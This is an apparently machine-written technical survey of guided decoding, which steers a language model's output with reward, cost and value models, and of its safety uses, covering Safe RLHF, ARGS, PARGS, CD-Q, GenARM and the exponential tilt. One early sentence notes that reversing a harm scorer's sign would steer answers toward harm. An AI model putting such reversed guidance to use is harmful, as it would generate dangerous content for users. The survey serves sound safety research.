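# Guiding language-model decoding with reward, cost and value models: methods, safety uses and misuse

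## How a second model can steer what a language model writes

Guided decoding techniques control what a large language model writes without changing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The model that does the writing, called the base model, produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A second model scores the possible continuations, and these scores affect which one is added to the text. If the second model predicts harm, its scores can steer an answer away from harm, or toward it if someone reverses their sign.

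### Logits, probabilities and sampling

At every step the base model takes in a prefix, which is the prompt together with the part of the response written so far. For each token in its vocabulary, often 20,000 or more, it computes a number, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{e^{z_v/T}}{\sum_u e^{z_u/T}}$$

Here $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that flattens the distribution when high and sharpens it when low. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the prefix and repeats until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of the tokens drawn at each step.

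Suppose a language model is choosing among only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding 2 to the last logit changes the probabilities to 42%, 16% and 42%. The token that was least likely is now as likely as the top one, though the base model itself hasn't changed. Much of guided decoding consists of deciding how much to add to which logits.

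Sampling software often trims the list of possible tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities to add up to one and draws from those. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods, that a fixed k cuts off reasonable tokens when the probabilities are spread out and can let in poor ones when they are concentrated. Top-p sampling adapts the size of the list by keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token every time. Guided decoding can also use the base model's top k tokens as a shortlist for the scorer, because scoring every token in the vocabulary is slow.

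### Reward, cost and value models

A reward model takes a prompt and a finished response and returns one number for quality. Its training data usually consist of comparisons, in which a person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects the picks to the scores:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

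Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the response that the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the other one and $R$ the reward. If two responses score 3 and 2, the model predicts that people will prefer the first about 73% of the time. Training adjusts $R$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) tested such predictions on comparisons outside the training set. Reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident.

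The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten to every reward changes no prediction, so a reward of 3 means nothing by itself. This is acceptable for ranking but awkward for safety, where we want to know whether a response is harmful, not just whether it is worse than another.

A cost model scores harmfulness, and Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, gave it a meaningful zero. They trained it on pairs in which $y_w$ is the *more harmful* response, and added a second term that uses a plain label $s$ for each response, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless:

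$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(s_w\,C(x,y_w)) + \log\sigma(s_l\,C(x,y_l))\big]$$

The second term pushes the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of harmless ones below it, as if each response were also compared with an imaginary one on the border between safe and unsafe. Working instructions for a burglary might have a cost of +6 and a refusal a cost of −4. This gives a rule such as "cost must stay below zero" a definite meaning. Harmlessness improved much less when Dai and colleagues used the output of an ordinary safety classifier as the cost.

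Both kinds of model score finished responses, but the language model must choose each token before the response is finished. A value model predicts, from the text so far (the prefix), the score that the finished response will get. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2024) defines this value as the expected reward if the base model continues from that prefix. If the score is 1 for a safe response and 0 for an unsafe one, a prefix that opens with a clear refusal might have a value of 0.97, meaning a 97% chance that the finished response will be safe. A cost-value model, which predicts eventual harm, would give the same prefix 0.03.

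One more quantity records how far the scores have pulled the text from what the base model would have written. The KL divergence of a guided distribution $\pi$ from the base distribution $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is

$$KL(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_v \pi(v)\,\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

The divergence is zero when the guided and base distributions agree. If the base model splits its probability evenly between two tokens and guidance makes the split 90 to 10, the divergence is about 0.37. Taking the same sum over whole responses instead of single tokens gives the response-level divergence. Mudgal and colleagues use this as a proxy for damage to the base model's abilities, since a high score is of little use if the text is incoherent.

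### Why safety work uses two scorers

Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict in practice. Bai and colleagues found that a reward model trained mainly to judge one did much worse than chance at judging the other, though a single model trained on both kinds of data could learn both.

Dai and colleagues traced part of the problem to how responses were annotated. In their example, a user asks how to become a serial killer. One response gives an organized, detailed answer, while the other declines and mentions the law. The first is more helpful and the second more harmless, so an annotator who can give only one verdict has to decide how much each quality counts, and annotators decide differently. Dai and colleagues therefore asked for separate rankings of helpfulness and harmlessness, and trained a reward model on the first and a cost model on the second. Annotators agreed 69.00% of the time on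 helpfulness and 66.53% on safety, against 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the comparisons, and this noise in the training data carried over to the models. On test data pooled from three rounds of collection, the reward model ranked 73.95% of pairs correctly and the cost model 70.44%. The cost model was more accurate, at 85.83%, on the simpler question of whether a response was safe.

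Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) changes a language model's weights to raise a reward model's score. Safe RLHF also aims to keep the average cost under a limit. After three rounds of Safe RLHF, annotators judged 2.45% of responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, down from 53.08% for the starting model, Alpaca-7B. The limit applies only to the average, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet it.

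Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), an overlapping group at Peking University, later ran the comparison on newer models in *PKU-SafeRLHF*. They fine-tuned three Alpaca models, once with single preferences and once with separate ones. Separate preferences gave higher win rates over the starting model on both qualities in all three cases. For the second model, the harmlessness win rate rose from 88.6% to 94.0%. The training algorithm changed along with the data, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the annotation alone.

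### The preference data

Three public datasets from this line of work recur in experiments on guided decoding.

| Dataset | Source of the text | Comparisons | Safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | Conversations between crowdworkers and Anthropic's models | About 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmfulness | None |
| BeaverTails (2023) | 16,851 prompts, largely from red-teaming | 361,903 on each of helpfulness and harmlessness | Safe or unsafe, 14 harm categories |
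| PKU-SafeRLHF (2024) | 44,600 prompts, mostly machine-written; answers from Llama-family models | 166,800 | Safe or unsafe, 19 harm categories, three severity levels |

For HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chatted with a model and chose between two replies at each turn. For the helpfulness half of the data, they picked the better reply. For the other half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and picked the *more harmful* reply, so those conversations tend to get worse as they go on. Bai and colleagues came to think this had made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless, and advised others to have users choose the better reply. Researchers on the team agreed with the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

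Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, had annotators judge each question and answer together, so an alarming question with a responsible answer counts as safe. The dataset has 333,963 labels for 99,734 distinct question–answer pairs, because several people judged each pair. Annotators agreed on the safe-or-unsafe label 81.68% of the time but on the harmlessness ranking only 60.91%, which suggests that the labels are cleaner training data for a scorer than the rankings. PKU-SafeRLHF adds ratings of severity, from minor harm that a person can recover from unaided to lasting harm on a scale that calls for national or international resources.

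These datasets are still used. *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026) uses HH-RLHF with Qwen3-8B, a recent base model, and a 10,000-sample version of PKU-SafeRLHF with the much older Alpaca-7B.

### Propose, score, choose

Every method of guided decoding follows the same steps. The base model produces candidates, and a second model scores them. A rule then either selects one candidate or adjusts the probabilities before the base model samples again.

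ARGS, short for Alignment as Reward-Guided Search, applies the cycle to single tokens. The base model supplies its top k tokens, and a reward model scores the text so far with each one added. The program multiplies each reward by a fixed weight, adds the result to the base model's score for that token, and in the greedy version picks the token with the highest total. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026), which uses ARGS as a baseline, sets k to 25 and the weight to 0.5 or 1, depending on the benchmark.

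The second model can also score candidates longer than a single token. Best-of-N sampling draws N complete responses and returns the one with the highest score. Blockwise selection samples several short continuations, keeps the highest-scoring one, and repeats the process from there.

### From topic control to human preferences

*Plug and Play Language Models* (PPLM), an early paper by Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), controlled the topic and sentiment of text from GPT-2, an OpenAI model, without retraining it. The method attached a classifier with as little as one 100,000th of GPT-2's parameters. Before sampling each token, it computed and applied small changes to GPT-2's internal activations that would make the desired attribute more likely. With a toxicity classifier and the changes reversed to make toxicity less likely, the toxic share of GPT-2's output under adversarial prompts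 fell from 63.6% to 4.6%. On ordinary prompts that named an ethnic or religious group, toxicity fell for two groups but rose from 8% to 10% for a third.

PPLM was slow. Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020) measured it at 3.1 seconds per token on the largest GPT-2, compared with 0.06 seconds for the model alone. Their own method, *GeDi*, took 0.095 seconds. It runs a small language model twice, once with a code for the wanted attribute and once with a code for the unwanted one, then uses Bayes' rule to combine the two sets of predictions and score every possible next token at once.

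*FUDGE* (Future Discriminators for Generation; Yang and Klein, 2021) introduced the idea behind value models. It trained a classifier on prefixes, each given the label of the finished text, and used it to rescore the base model's top 200 tokens. When guided toward the topic of space, the system wrote about a "mysterious ship" even though "ship" was not on its list of space words, because the phrase led easily to a word that was. It completed Shakespeare's couplets in correct metre and rhyme 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned model and 0% for PPLM. The test was narrow, since the automatic checker passed only 45% of Shakespeare's own lines. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) combined a base model with an "expert" language model tuned on desirable text and an "anti-expert" tuned on undesirable text, and showed that small experts and anti-experts could steer the far larger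 GPT-3.

By 2024 the target had become human preference in general. Mudgal and colleagues' controlled decoding tied prefix scoring to reinforcement learning. Its scorer estimates a value, and guidance trades that value against KL divergence. *ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) guided decoding with a reward model of the kind used in RLHF. Average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding, and GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the guided text or called a tie in 64.33% of cases. The second figure is more informative, because a method that searches for high reward should raise reward, but counting ties inflates that figure.

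### Why leave the weights alone

Avoiding the expense of fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new data, was the first reason to steer a model with a second one, but never the only reason. That expense has grown with the models. Fine-tuning may also need a separate run for each attribute and, as Yang and Klein observe, tends to bring in other features of the new data along with the desired one. A separate scorer can serve several base models if they divide text into the same tokens, and several scorers can work together. The user can adjust the strength of the guidance for each request, and setting it to zero restores the original model. Some of these methods need only the base model's output probabilities, so people can use them without access to the weights.

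Steering with a second model takes extra computation for every response and may not succeed. FUDGE cannot guarantee that the text will have the target attribute, because its classifier is an approximation and it considers only 200 candidates for each next token.

Guided decoding is closely related to fine-tuning, input filtering and contrastive decoding. Fine-tuning, including RLHF and Safe RLHF, changes the model's weights. The finished model runs at its normal speed, but its balance between goals is hard to adjust afterwards. An input filter blocks a prompt or lets it through, and has no influence on the wording of an answer. Contrastive decoding is the most similar to guided decoding because it also alters logits as the text is generated. However, it calculates the adjustment by comparing language models, typically by subtracting the logits of a weaker or less desirable one, and needs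 no trained scorer. DExperts works this way, while GeDi is a borderline case because it turns a contrast between two predictions into a classifier's score. *Adversarial Contrastive Decoding* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) treats contrastive methods as a kind of guided decoding, whereas Wang and colleagues treat the two as separate.

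## Predicting how an unfinished response will end

To guide decoding one token at a time, a scorer has to judge text that stops in the middle of a sentence. What it needs is the prefix's value, the expected final score if the base model writes the rest. For a prompt $x$ and a response written as far as token $t$,

$$V(x, y_{1:t}) = \mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1:T}\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

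where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the base model and $r$ is the score of the finished response.

Suppose a user asks how to get back at a noisy neighbour, and the response so far is "There are a few things you could". We let the base model finish it ten times. Seven completions suggest a conversation or a letter to the landlord, and three suggest damaging the neighbour's car. If safe completions score 1 and unsafe ones score 0, the average gives an estimate of V = 0.7. This estimate is rough, because a prefix whose true value was 0.5 would also give exactly seven safe completions out of ten about 12% of the time.

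Sampling like this during decoding is very slow. With 50 candidate tokens and ten completions each, the base model would write 500 completions to choose a single token. Transfer-Q reduces the work by using ten candidates and sampling only 20 further tokens for each. Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, found that it still took 130.53 seconds to generate a 128-token response, compared with 7.74 seconds for ARGS, which scores the unfinished text directly. Most methods therefore train a network to predict the value without sampling.

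The value of a prefix equals the average of the values one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities, and this property is useful for training. If the base model continues our example with "try" 75% of the time (value 0.9) and with "do" 25% of the time (value 0.1), the average is 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7. A sequence with this property is called a martingale, and *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) bases a safety filter on it. When the base model writes without guidance, the value rises at some tokens and falls at others, but its expected change is zero. Guidance makes the expected change positive by favouring tokens that raise the value.

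### Training on final scores

The simplest training method is the one FUDGE introduced. Mudgal and colleagues restate it for general rewards and call it CD-FUDGE. The base model writes a response to each training prompt, and a reward model or safety classifier scores the finished text. Every prefix of that response, down to the first token, then gets the final score as its target, and the value model $V_\theta$ learns to predict it by minimizing the squared error:

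$$\ell_F = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{1:t}) - r(x,y)\big)^2$$

Any single target may be misleading. If the neighbour response ends with the damaged car, its harmless opening words get a score of 0. But if the same opening occurs ten times, with seven targets of 1 and three of 0, the prediction with the smallest squared error is 0.7, which is the sampled value. Long prefixes almost never recur word for word, so the network has to average over similar prefixes. This takes a lot of text; Yang and Klein sampled ten million passages from GPT-2 for their poetry experiment.

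Mudgal and colleagues prove that, under regularity assumptions, training on this loss leads to a stationary point of the ideal loss, which uses the true values as targets. The proof requires training responses written by the base model. If people or another language model wrote them, the network instead learns how those writers tend to finish.

### Training on the next token's value

Mudgal and colleagues' own method, CD-Q, turns the averaging property into a training target. Reinforcement-learning researchers call that property a Bellman identity. The loss is

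$$\ell_Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t}\big(V_\theta(x,y_{1:t}) - \dot v_t\big)^2,\qquad v_t=\begin{cases}\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{1:t})\,V_\theta(x,y_{1:t},z) & \text{if the response continues}\\ r(x,y) & \text{if it has ended}\end{cases}$$

The dot means the training software treats the target as a fixed number, so each update moves the prediction toward the target. Only the end of a response has a real score, and at the start of training all the other targets are averages of guesses. As the predictions for nearly finished responses improve, so do the targets one token earlier, and predictions gradually become accurate earlier in the response.

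In the neighbour example, CD-Q computes a target of 0.7 from the two possible next tokens, whichever one the training response contains. CD-FUDGE would use 1 or 0, depending on how that response turned out. CD-Q's targets are less noisy, but errors in its predictions for later prefixes carry over to earlier ones. Because CD-Q weights the average by the base model's probabilities, the training responses can come from an existing dataset, but the base model has to be available during training.

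CD-Q also needs a value for every possible next token at every position. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (LARA; Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) made this computationally practical by building the value model like a language model. In one pass, it outputs a value for each token in the vocabulary instead of a logit.

Mudgal and colleagues compared the two training methods using response length as the reward, because length can be measured exactly. The CD-FUDGE value model's predictions of the length score of finished responses were much noisier than the other model's.

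### Why a reward model misjudges prefixes

ARGS has no value model and instead uses its reward model to score the unfinished text as if it were a complete response. These scores can be badly wrong about safety. An opening that agrees to a dangerous request may be scored as harmless because it contains nothing dangerous yet, even though most of its continuations are harmful. An opening such as "The safest way to" may score poorly because it is useless as a complete answer, despite being a promising start.

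Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show that the training objective causes the problem. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of finished responses, so a reward model can fit its training data perfectly and still give prefixes arbitrary scores. In their extreme example, the reward model gives 0 to every prefix and the correct score to the finished response, so guidance would do nothing until the last token. Real reward models are unlikely to behave like that, because a network's scores for fragments resemble its scores for similar finished texts, but training doesn't ensure that those scores are right. Xu and colleagues found that ARGS often produced gibberish as its responses got longer.

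The remedy that Rashid and colleagues propose, PARGS (Partial Alignment as Reward-Guided Sampling), trains the reward model on prefixes. It cuts the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$ at the same length $i$, and assumes that the first fragment is better than the second because the whole response was:

$$\mathcal{L}^i = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w^{1:i}) - r_\phi(x,y_l^{1:i})\big)$$

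With unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible model, applying $\sigma$ to the difference between two prefixes' scores gives the probability that a response beginning with the first will beat a response beginning with the second.

Chittepu and colleagues object that a prefix may not deserve the label of its full response. A rejected answer may go wrong only in its last sentence. Rashid and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty, noting that people find fragments hard to compare and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. On its own, though, this objection would also count against CD-FUDGE, which gives every prefix the final result too. In both methods, wrong labels on individual prefixes average out with enough data.

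Two differences are more serious. PARGS averages over continuations by whoever wrote the responses in the preference dataset, while a value model averages over the base model's own continuations. PARGS also predicts how often a prefix leads to a win, not how good or bad the result will be. A prefix that usually leads to slightly better answers but occasionally to a disastrous one can therefore score well, which is a flaw in a safety scorer. Rashid and colleagues also point out that the token probabilities PARGS produces correspond to a ratio of two different RLHF-trained models, one for prefixes of length $i$ and one for length $i-1$, so no single RLHF model would write the same way. This is a compromise, because computing the exact probabilities would mean summing over every possible continuation, and the number of continuations grows exponentially with length.

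### Scores from the probabilities of language models

Another way to score prefixes is to train a language model and use its token probabilities as rewards. GenARM's scorer, which Xu and colleagues call an autoregressive reward model, defines the reward of a response as a sum of log-probabilities:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_t \log \pi_r(y_t\mid x,y_{1:t-1})$$

Here $\pi_r$ is a language model trained for scoring, using ordinary preference pairs and the usual Bradley–Terry loss, with these sums, multiplied by a constant, in place of the rewards. One pass through $\pi_r$ then scores every possible next token. Xu and colleagues trained such a model on harmlessness comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. In two answers about dealing with people who disagree with you, it scored "respect" and "kind" high and "ignore" and "cruel" low.

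Xu and colleagues prove that nothing is lost by requiring a reward to be a log-probability. Any reward function becomes a log-probability if we subtract a number that depends only on the prompt, and this changes no Bradley–Terry prediction. The requirement also removes the arbitrariness that Rashid and colleagues identified. Because probabilities must add up to one, the probability of a prefix must equal the total probability of all the responses that begin with it, so the scores of finished responses determine the scores of prefixes. These prefix scores still differ from the value defined above, because the total includes responses the base model would almost never write.

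On 300 prompts from HH-RLHF, with GPT-4 as judge, GenARM won 65.33% of comparisons with ARGS and lost 26.44%. Xu and colleagues also compared both methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GenARM roughly matched DPO, winning 48.00% of comparisons and losing 45.11%, while ARGS lost 70.67%. GenARM took 7.28 seconds to generate 128 tokens, slightly less than ARGS, so its advantage over ARGS didn't come from extra computation. *UniARM* (2026) extends this kind of scorer to guide a model toward several objectives at once.

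A pair of existing language models can also supply values without any further training. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, compare a model tuned on preferences, $\pi^*$, with the same model before tuning, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

$$V^*(x,y_{1:t}) - V^*(x) = \log\frac{\pi^*(y_{1:t}\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{1:t}\mid x)}$$

If tuning raised a token's probability from 10% to 30%, that token adds log 3, or about 1.10, to the value. A token whose probability fell from 20% to 5% subtracts about 1.39. Liu, Zhou and colleagues call this an implicit value, in contrast to the explicit value that a trained prefix scorer outputs. The star in $V^*$ indicates that the value assumes the optimally tuned model, rather than the base model, will write the rest of the response.

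The experiments behind Integrated Value Guidance tested implicit and explicit values on movie-review sentiment and on summaries, using the smallest GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to guide versions with up to 1.5 billion. When the guidance adjusted individual tokens, implicit values clearly improved sentiment control and explicit values had very little effect. When it chose between chunks of several tokens, explicit values helped a lot on both tasks and implicit values helped less. The combined method therefore uses implicit values for tokens and explicit values for chunks. The explicit scorer had learned from the responses in a preference dataset, not from fresh samples by the larger models it was guiding, so the test may understate how well a scorer trained on such samples can guide single tokens. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of instruction following, the combined method raised Mistral-7B-Instruct's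 win rate against GPT-4 Turbo from 19.51% to 26.51%. It requires running two extra language models at every token and a third scorer at the end of each chunk.

### Small classifiers on the base model's hidden states

The base model produces hidden states, long lists of numbers that represent the text so far, as it computes the next token. A small classifier, or probe, can predict from these hidden states how the response will end. The base model has already done most of the computation, so a probe needs far less than a second language model would.

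*ForeSight* (2026) trains a probe to predict, right after the first token, whether the full response will be harmful. For each training prompt, the target model writes a full response and an external evaluator labels it harmful or harmless. The probe learns to predict that label from the hidden states of several layers at the first token. Because it predicts the harmfulness of the response rather than of the request, it should give a low harm score when the model is about to refuse a dangerous request.

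*SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) directly tests whether a probe's score behaves like a value. The test used 500 pairs of a query and a response prefix that annotators had marked as safe so far. In 350 of them, the prefix came from an example labelled unsafe. The model continued each prefix several times, and the researchers grouped the continuations by the probe's score at the last safe token. Higher scores consistently went with a larger share of unsafe continuations, so the probe was detecting danger before any appeared in the text. This is enough for ranking candidates, but blocking them at a fixed threshold also requires scores that match actual frequencies. The test provides little evidence of that for ordinary use, because 70% of its prefixes came from unsafe examples.

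Probes need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell API access rarely give. They can also use only information that is easy to extract from the hidden states. When Yang and Klein tried to make PPLM write rhyming couplets, its classifiers for metre and rhyme, which worked from GPT-2's last hidden layer, were very poor. FUDGE's classifiers, which read the text itself, learned both.

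### How accurate the predictions are

Mudgal and colleagues checked how often their value models, and the reward model those learned from, ranked the preferred response higher in 1,500 test pairs of finished responses from HH-RLHF. A finished response leaves nothing to predict, so a perfect value model would match the reward model. The reward model was right 70.9% of the time, while the value models CD-FUDGE and CD-Q were right 62.9% and 63.1% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the value models kept only a little over 60% of the reward model's advantage over chance.

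Mudgal and colleagues attribute the result to noise in the training data. Overfitting doesn't explain it, since both value models did about equally well on the training pairs. The difference between the training and test data may also have contributed, because the value models learned from prompts in a collection of Reddit conversations and were tested on HH-RLHF dialogues. Mudgal and colleagues consider good performance on this test necessary but not sufficient for a reliable scorer. The test contains no unfinished responses, which are harder to judge and are what a value model is meant to score.

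Comparisons of the finished systems differ on which scorer is best. Chittepu and colleagues guided Llama-3.2-3B with ARGS, PARGS and CD-Q on 1,024 prompts from BeaverTails, rescoring the 50 most probable tokens at each step. CD-Q did best of the three when GPT-4o-mini rated the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. CD-Q was also the most harmless when scored by a separate reward model and cost model, but by those scores all three methods made the answers less helpful than the unguided model's.

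Chittepu and colleagues' explanation is that CD-Q estimates the expected future reward, while ARGS applies a reward model to text it was never trained on and PARGS relies on inherited labels. This agrees with the theory, but the experiment didn't isolate it from other differences between the systems. CD-Q had no public code, so the team wrote its own version, with a different architecture from the other two scorers.

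Rashid and colleagues had earlier found nearly the opposite order. They measured average reward with a separate reward model that had played no part in the guidance:

| Method | Reddit summaries (GPT-2 large) | HH dialogue (Llama-2-7B) | UltraFeedback instructions (Zephyr-7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k sampling, no guidance | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| CD-FUDGE | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
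| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |

The difference is large only for the summaries. On HH dialogue, the standard errors of about 0.2 are too large to separate the three guided methods by reward. GPT-4 preferred PARGS to CD-FUDGE in 52% of cases and called 8% ties. Rashid and colleagues used CD-FUDGE instead of CD-Q, citing Mudgal and colleagues' finding that the two were similar. Rashid and colleagues were also testing their own method, whereas Chittepu and colleagues had no stake in CD-Q. The two studies used different base models, tasks and judges, so it remains unclear how PARGS ranks against the value models. ARGS did not come first in either study, and it lost clearly to GenARM.

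### Guidance changes what it predicts

V describes how the base model would continue on its own. Once V's scores influence the choice of tokens, the base model is no longer writing the rest alone, so the guided system has its own value function, which Einbinder and colleagues write as $V^q$ for a guided distribution $q$. In the neighbour example, V is 0.7 because the base model chooses "do", which has a value of 0.1, a quarter of the time. A guided system that always avoids "do" has at least a 90% chance of ending safely from the same prefix.

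Einbinder and colleagues propose a filter that blocks every token whose value is below a threshold. They prove that, with exact values, the filtered system's chance of a safe ending is never lower than V. V can therefore only underestimate that chance, which is reassuring for safety, but ranking candidates by V can still put them in the wrong order. Suppose every continuation of prefix A has a value of 0.7, while the continuations of prefix B are evenly split between 0.95 and 0.25. V is higher for A (0.7) than for B (0.6), but a guided system that can avoid B's 0.25 continuations would do better with B.

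Whether this is a mistake depends on the goal. Mudgal and colleagues define their objective one token at a time, measuring the benefit of each choice as if the base model would write everything after it. V is exactly the right quantity for that objective. RLHF's objective concerns whole responses, so the correct value assumes that the rest will be written by the optimal guided model, which nobody has because finding it is the goal.

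Strong guidance produces prefixes that the base model rarely would, so a value model trained on the base model's samples has few similar examples in its training data. Its predictions are likely to be worst where the guidance has had the most effect.

In *Evolutionary Guided Decoding*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) try to close this gap by retraining the value model. Their method, iterative value refinement, first samples four responses per prompt from the base model and trains a value model on their final scores, as FUDGE does. This value model then guides the base model as it answers the prompts again, and the next value model learns from the guided responses. The method normally uses two rounds.

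Tests of the refined method used HH-RLHF dialogue, with a one-billion-parameter value model guiding Llama-3-8B. One baseline was Value Augmented Sampling (VAS), whose training targets combine the final score with estimates from later prefixes. When GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the base model's, it preferred the refined method in 77.52% of cases, VAS in 68.49%, FUDGE in 64.85% and fine-tuning with DPO in 72.45%. Training the refined method took about eight times as much computation as training FUDGE or VAS, and half as much as DPO.

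Part of that improvement comes from sampling four responses per prompt, which is unrelated to the moving target. To separate the two effects, Liu, Li and colleagues also ran the method without the second round, which trains on guided text. In a block-by-block search, average reward on dialogue was about 2.7 for FUDGE and VAS, 2.8 with four samples and no second round, and 3.1 with the second round. A third round raised it only to 3.15. More data alone probably doesn't explain the second round's gain, because going from four samples to five in the first round added little. On summaries, however, the second round raised the reward only from 4.25 to 4.3. The researchers argue informally, but do not prove, that repeated rounds approach the optimal value.

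Other results suggest that a value model can tolerate considerable mismatch between the language model whose responses it was trained on and the one it guides. Mudgal and colleagues moved a CD-Q scorer to larger PaLM 2 models without retraining it, and it still performed on par with best-of-N sampling. Liu, Li and colleagues trained a value model on responses from a three-billion-parameter Llama, and it raised the reward of the one- and eight-billion-parameter versions by similar amounts.

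Liu, Li and colleagues tested whether a value model improves safety more when it is trained on responses from the model it guides. They trained one value model on responses from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and another on responses from an "uncensored" version with its safety training undone, then measured the share of safe responses to 200 jailbreak prompts. For the safety-trained Llama, the share rose from 92.87% to 96.14% with its own value model and to 97.48% with the uncensored model's. For the uncensored Llama, it rose from 65.27% to 81.04% with the safety-trained model's value model and to 86.17% with its own. The uncensored model's value model did better on both, but only on the safety-trained Llama did it beat the model's own value model, and its lead there of 1.34 points amounts to fewer than three responses in 200. The researchers suspect that the uncensored model's responses were more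 varied and so made better training data. A model that nearly always refuses produces few examples of responses that end badly for a value model to learn from.

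## Changing the probability of the next token

Suppose a user asks how to get into a locked car without the key. The base model has three candidates for the first word of its answer: "Force" with probability 0.6, "Call" with 0.3 and "Ask" with 0.1. A value model predicts the probability V that a response beginning with each word will be safe. "Force" mostly leads to instructions for a break-in, so its V is 0.2. "Call" mostly leads to advice to call a locksmith and has a V of 0.9, while "Ask" leads to advice to ask the car's owner and has a V of 0.95. If the base model chooses the first word without guidance from the value model, the average V is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.485.

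Always writing "Ask" would raise the average to 0.95. But a system that always picks the highest-valued token ignores the base model's probabilities, and its text soon stops making sense. Token-level methods therefore combine V with those probabilities, in different ways.

### The exponential tilt

Mudgal and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem. They look for the next-token distribution π that maximises

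$$J(\pi)=\lambda\sum_v \pi(v)\,V(v)\;-\;\sum_v \pi(v)\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}$$

Here V(v) is the value of the prefix with token v added. The first sum is the expected value and the second is the KL divergence from the base model. The guidance strength λ sets how much divergence to accept for a given gain in value.

To solve this, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one token to another. If π is already the best distribution, no such move can increase J, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every token. Differentiating J with respect to π(v) gives that worth, which has to equal some constant k:

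$$\lambda V(v)-\log\frac{\pi(v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}-1=k$$

Solving for π(v), and choosing k so that the probabilities add up to one, gives

$$\pi_\lambda(v)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,e^{\lambda V(v)}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_u \pi_{\text{ref}}(u)\,e^{\lambda V(u)}$$

This is the exponential tilt, also called the Gibbs policy. Rewriting the objective in terms of π_λ gives J(π) = log Z − KL(π‖π_λ), so every other distribution scores lower.

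With λ = 2, the tilt multiplies the probability of "Force" by e^0.4 ≈ 1.49, that of "Call" by e^1.8 ≈ 6.05 and that of "Ask" by e^1.9 ≈ 6.69. After rescaling to sum to one, the probabilities are about 0.26, 0.54 and 0.20. The expected value rises from 0.485 to about 0.72, and the KL divergence from the original distribution is 0.23. In practice, the software gets the same result by adding λV to each token's logit before applying the softmax.

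Because V lies between 0 and 1, a tilt of strength 2 can change the odds between two tokens by at most a factor of e², about 7.4. If the base model gives a harmful token a probability of 99.9%, its probability stays above 99% after the tilt.

Einbinder and colleagues derive the same formula by minimizing KL divergence while keeping the expected value at or above a threshold h. The strength λ then varies from step to step and is zero wherever the base model already meets the threshold. They prove that if the expected value stays at or above h at every step, the finished response is safe with probability at least h. But a dangerous token can remain likely even when the average meets the threshold. With h = 0.5, the base model's expected value of 0.485 is only slightly too low, so λ ≈ 0.12 is enough, and "Force" still has a 58% chance of being chosen.

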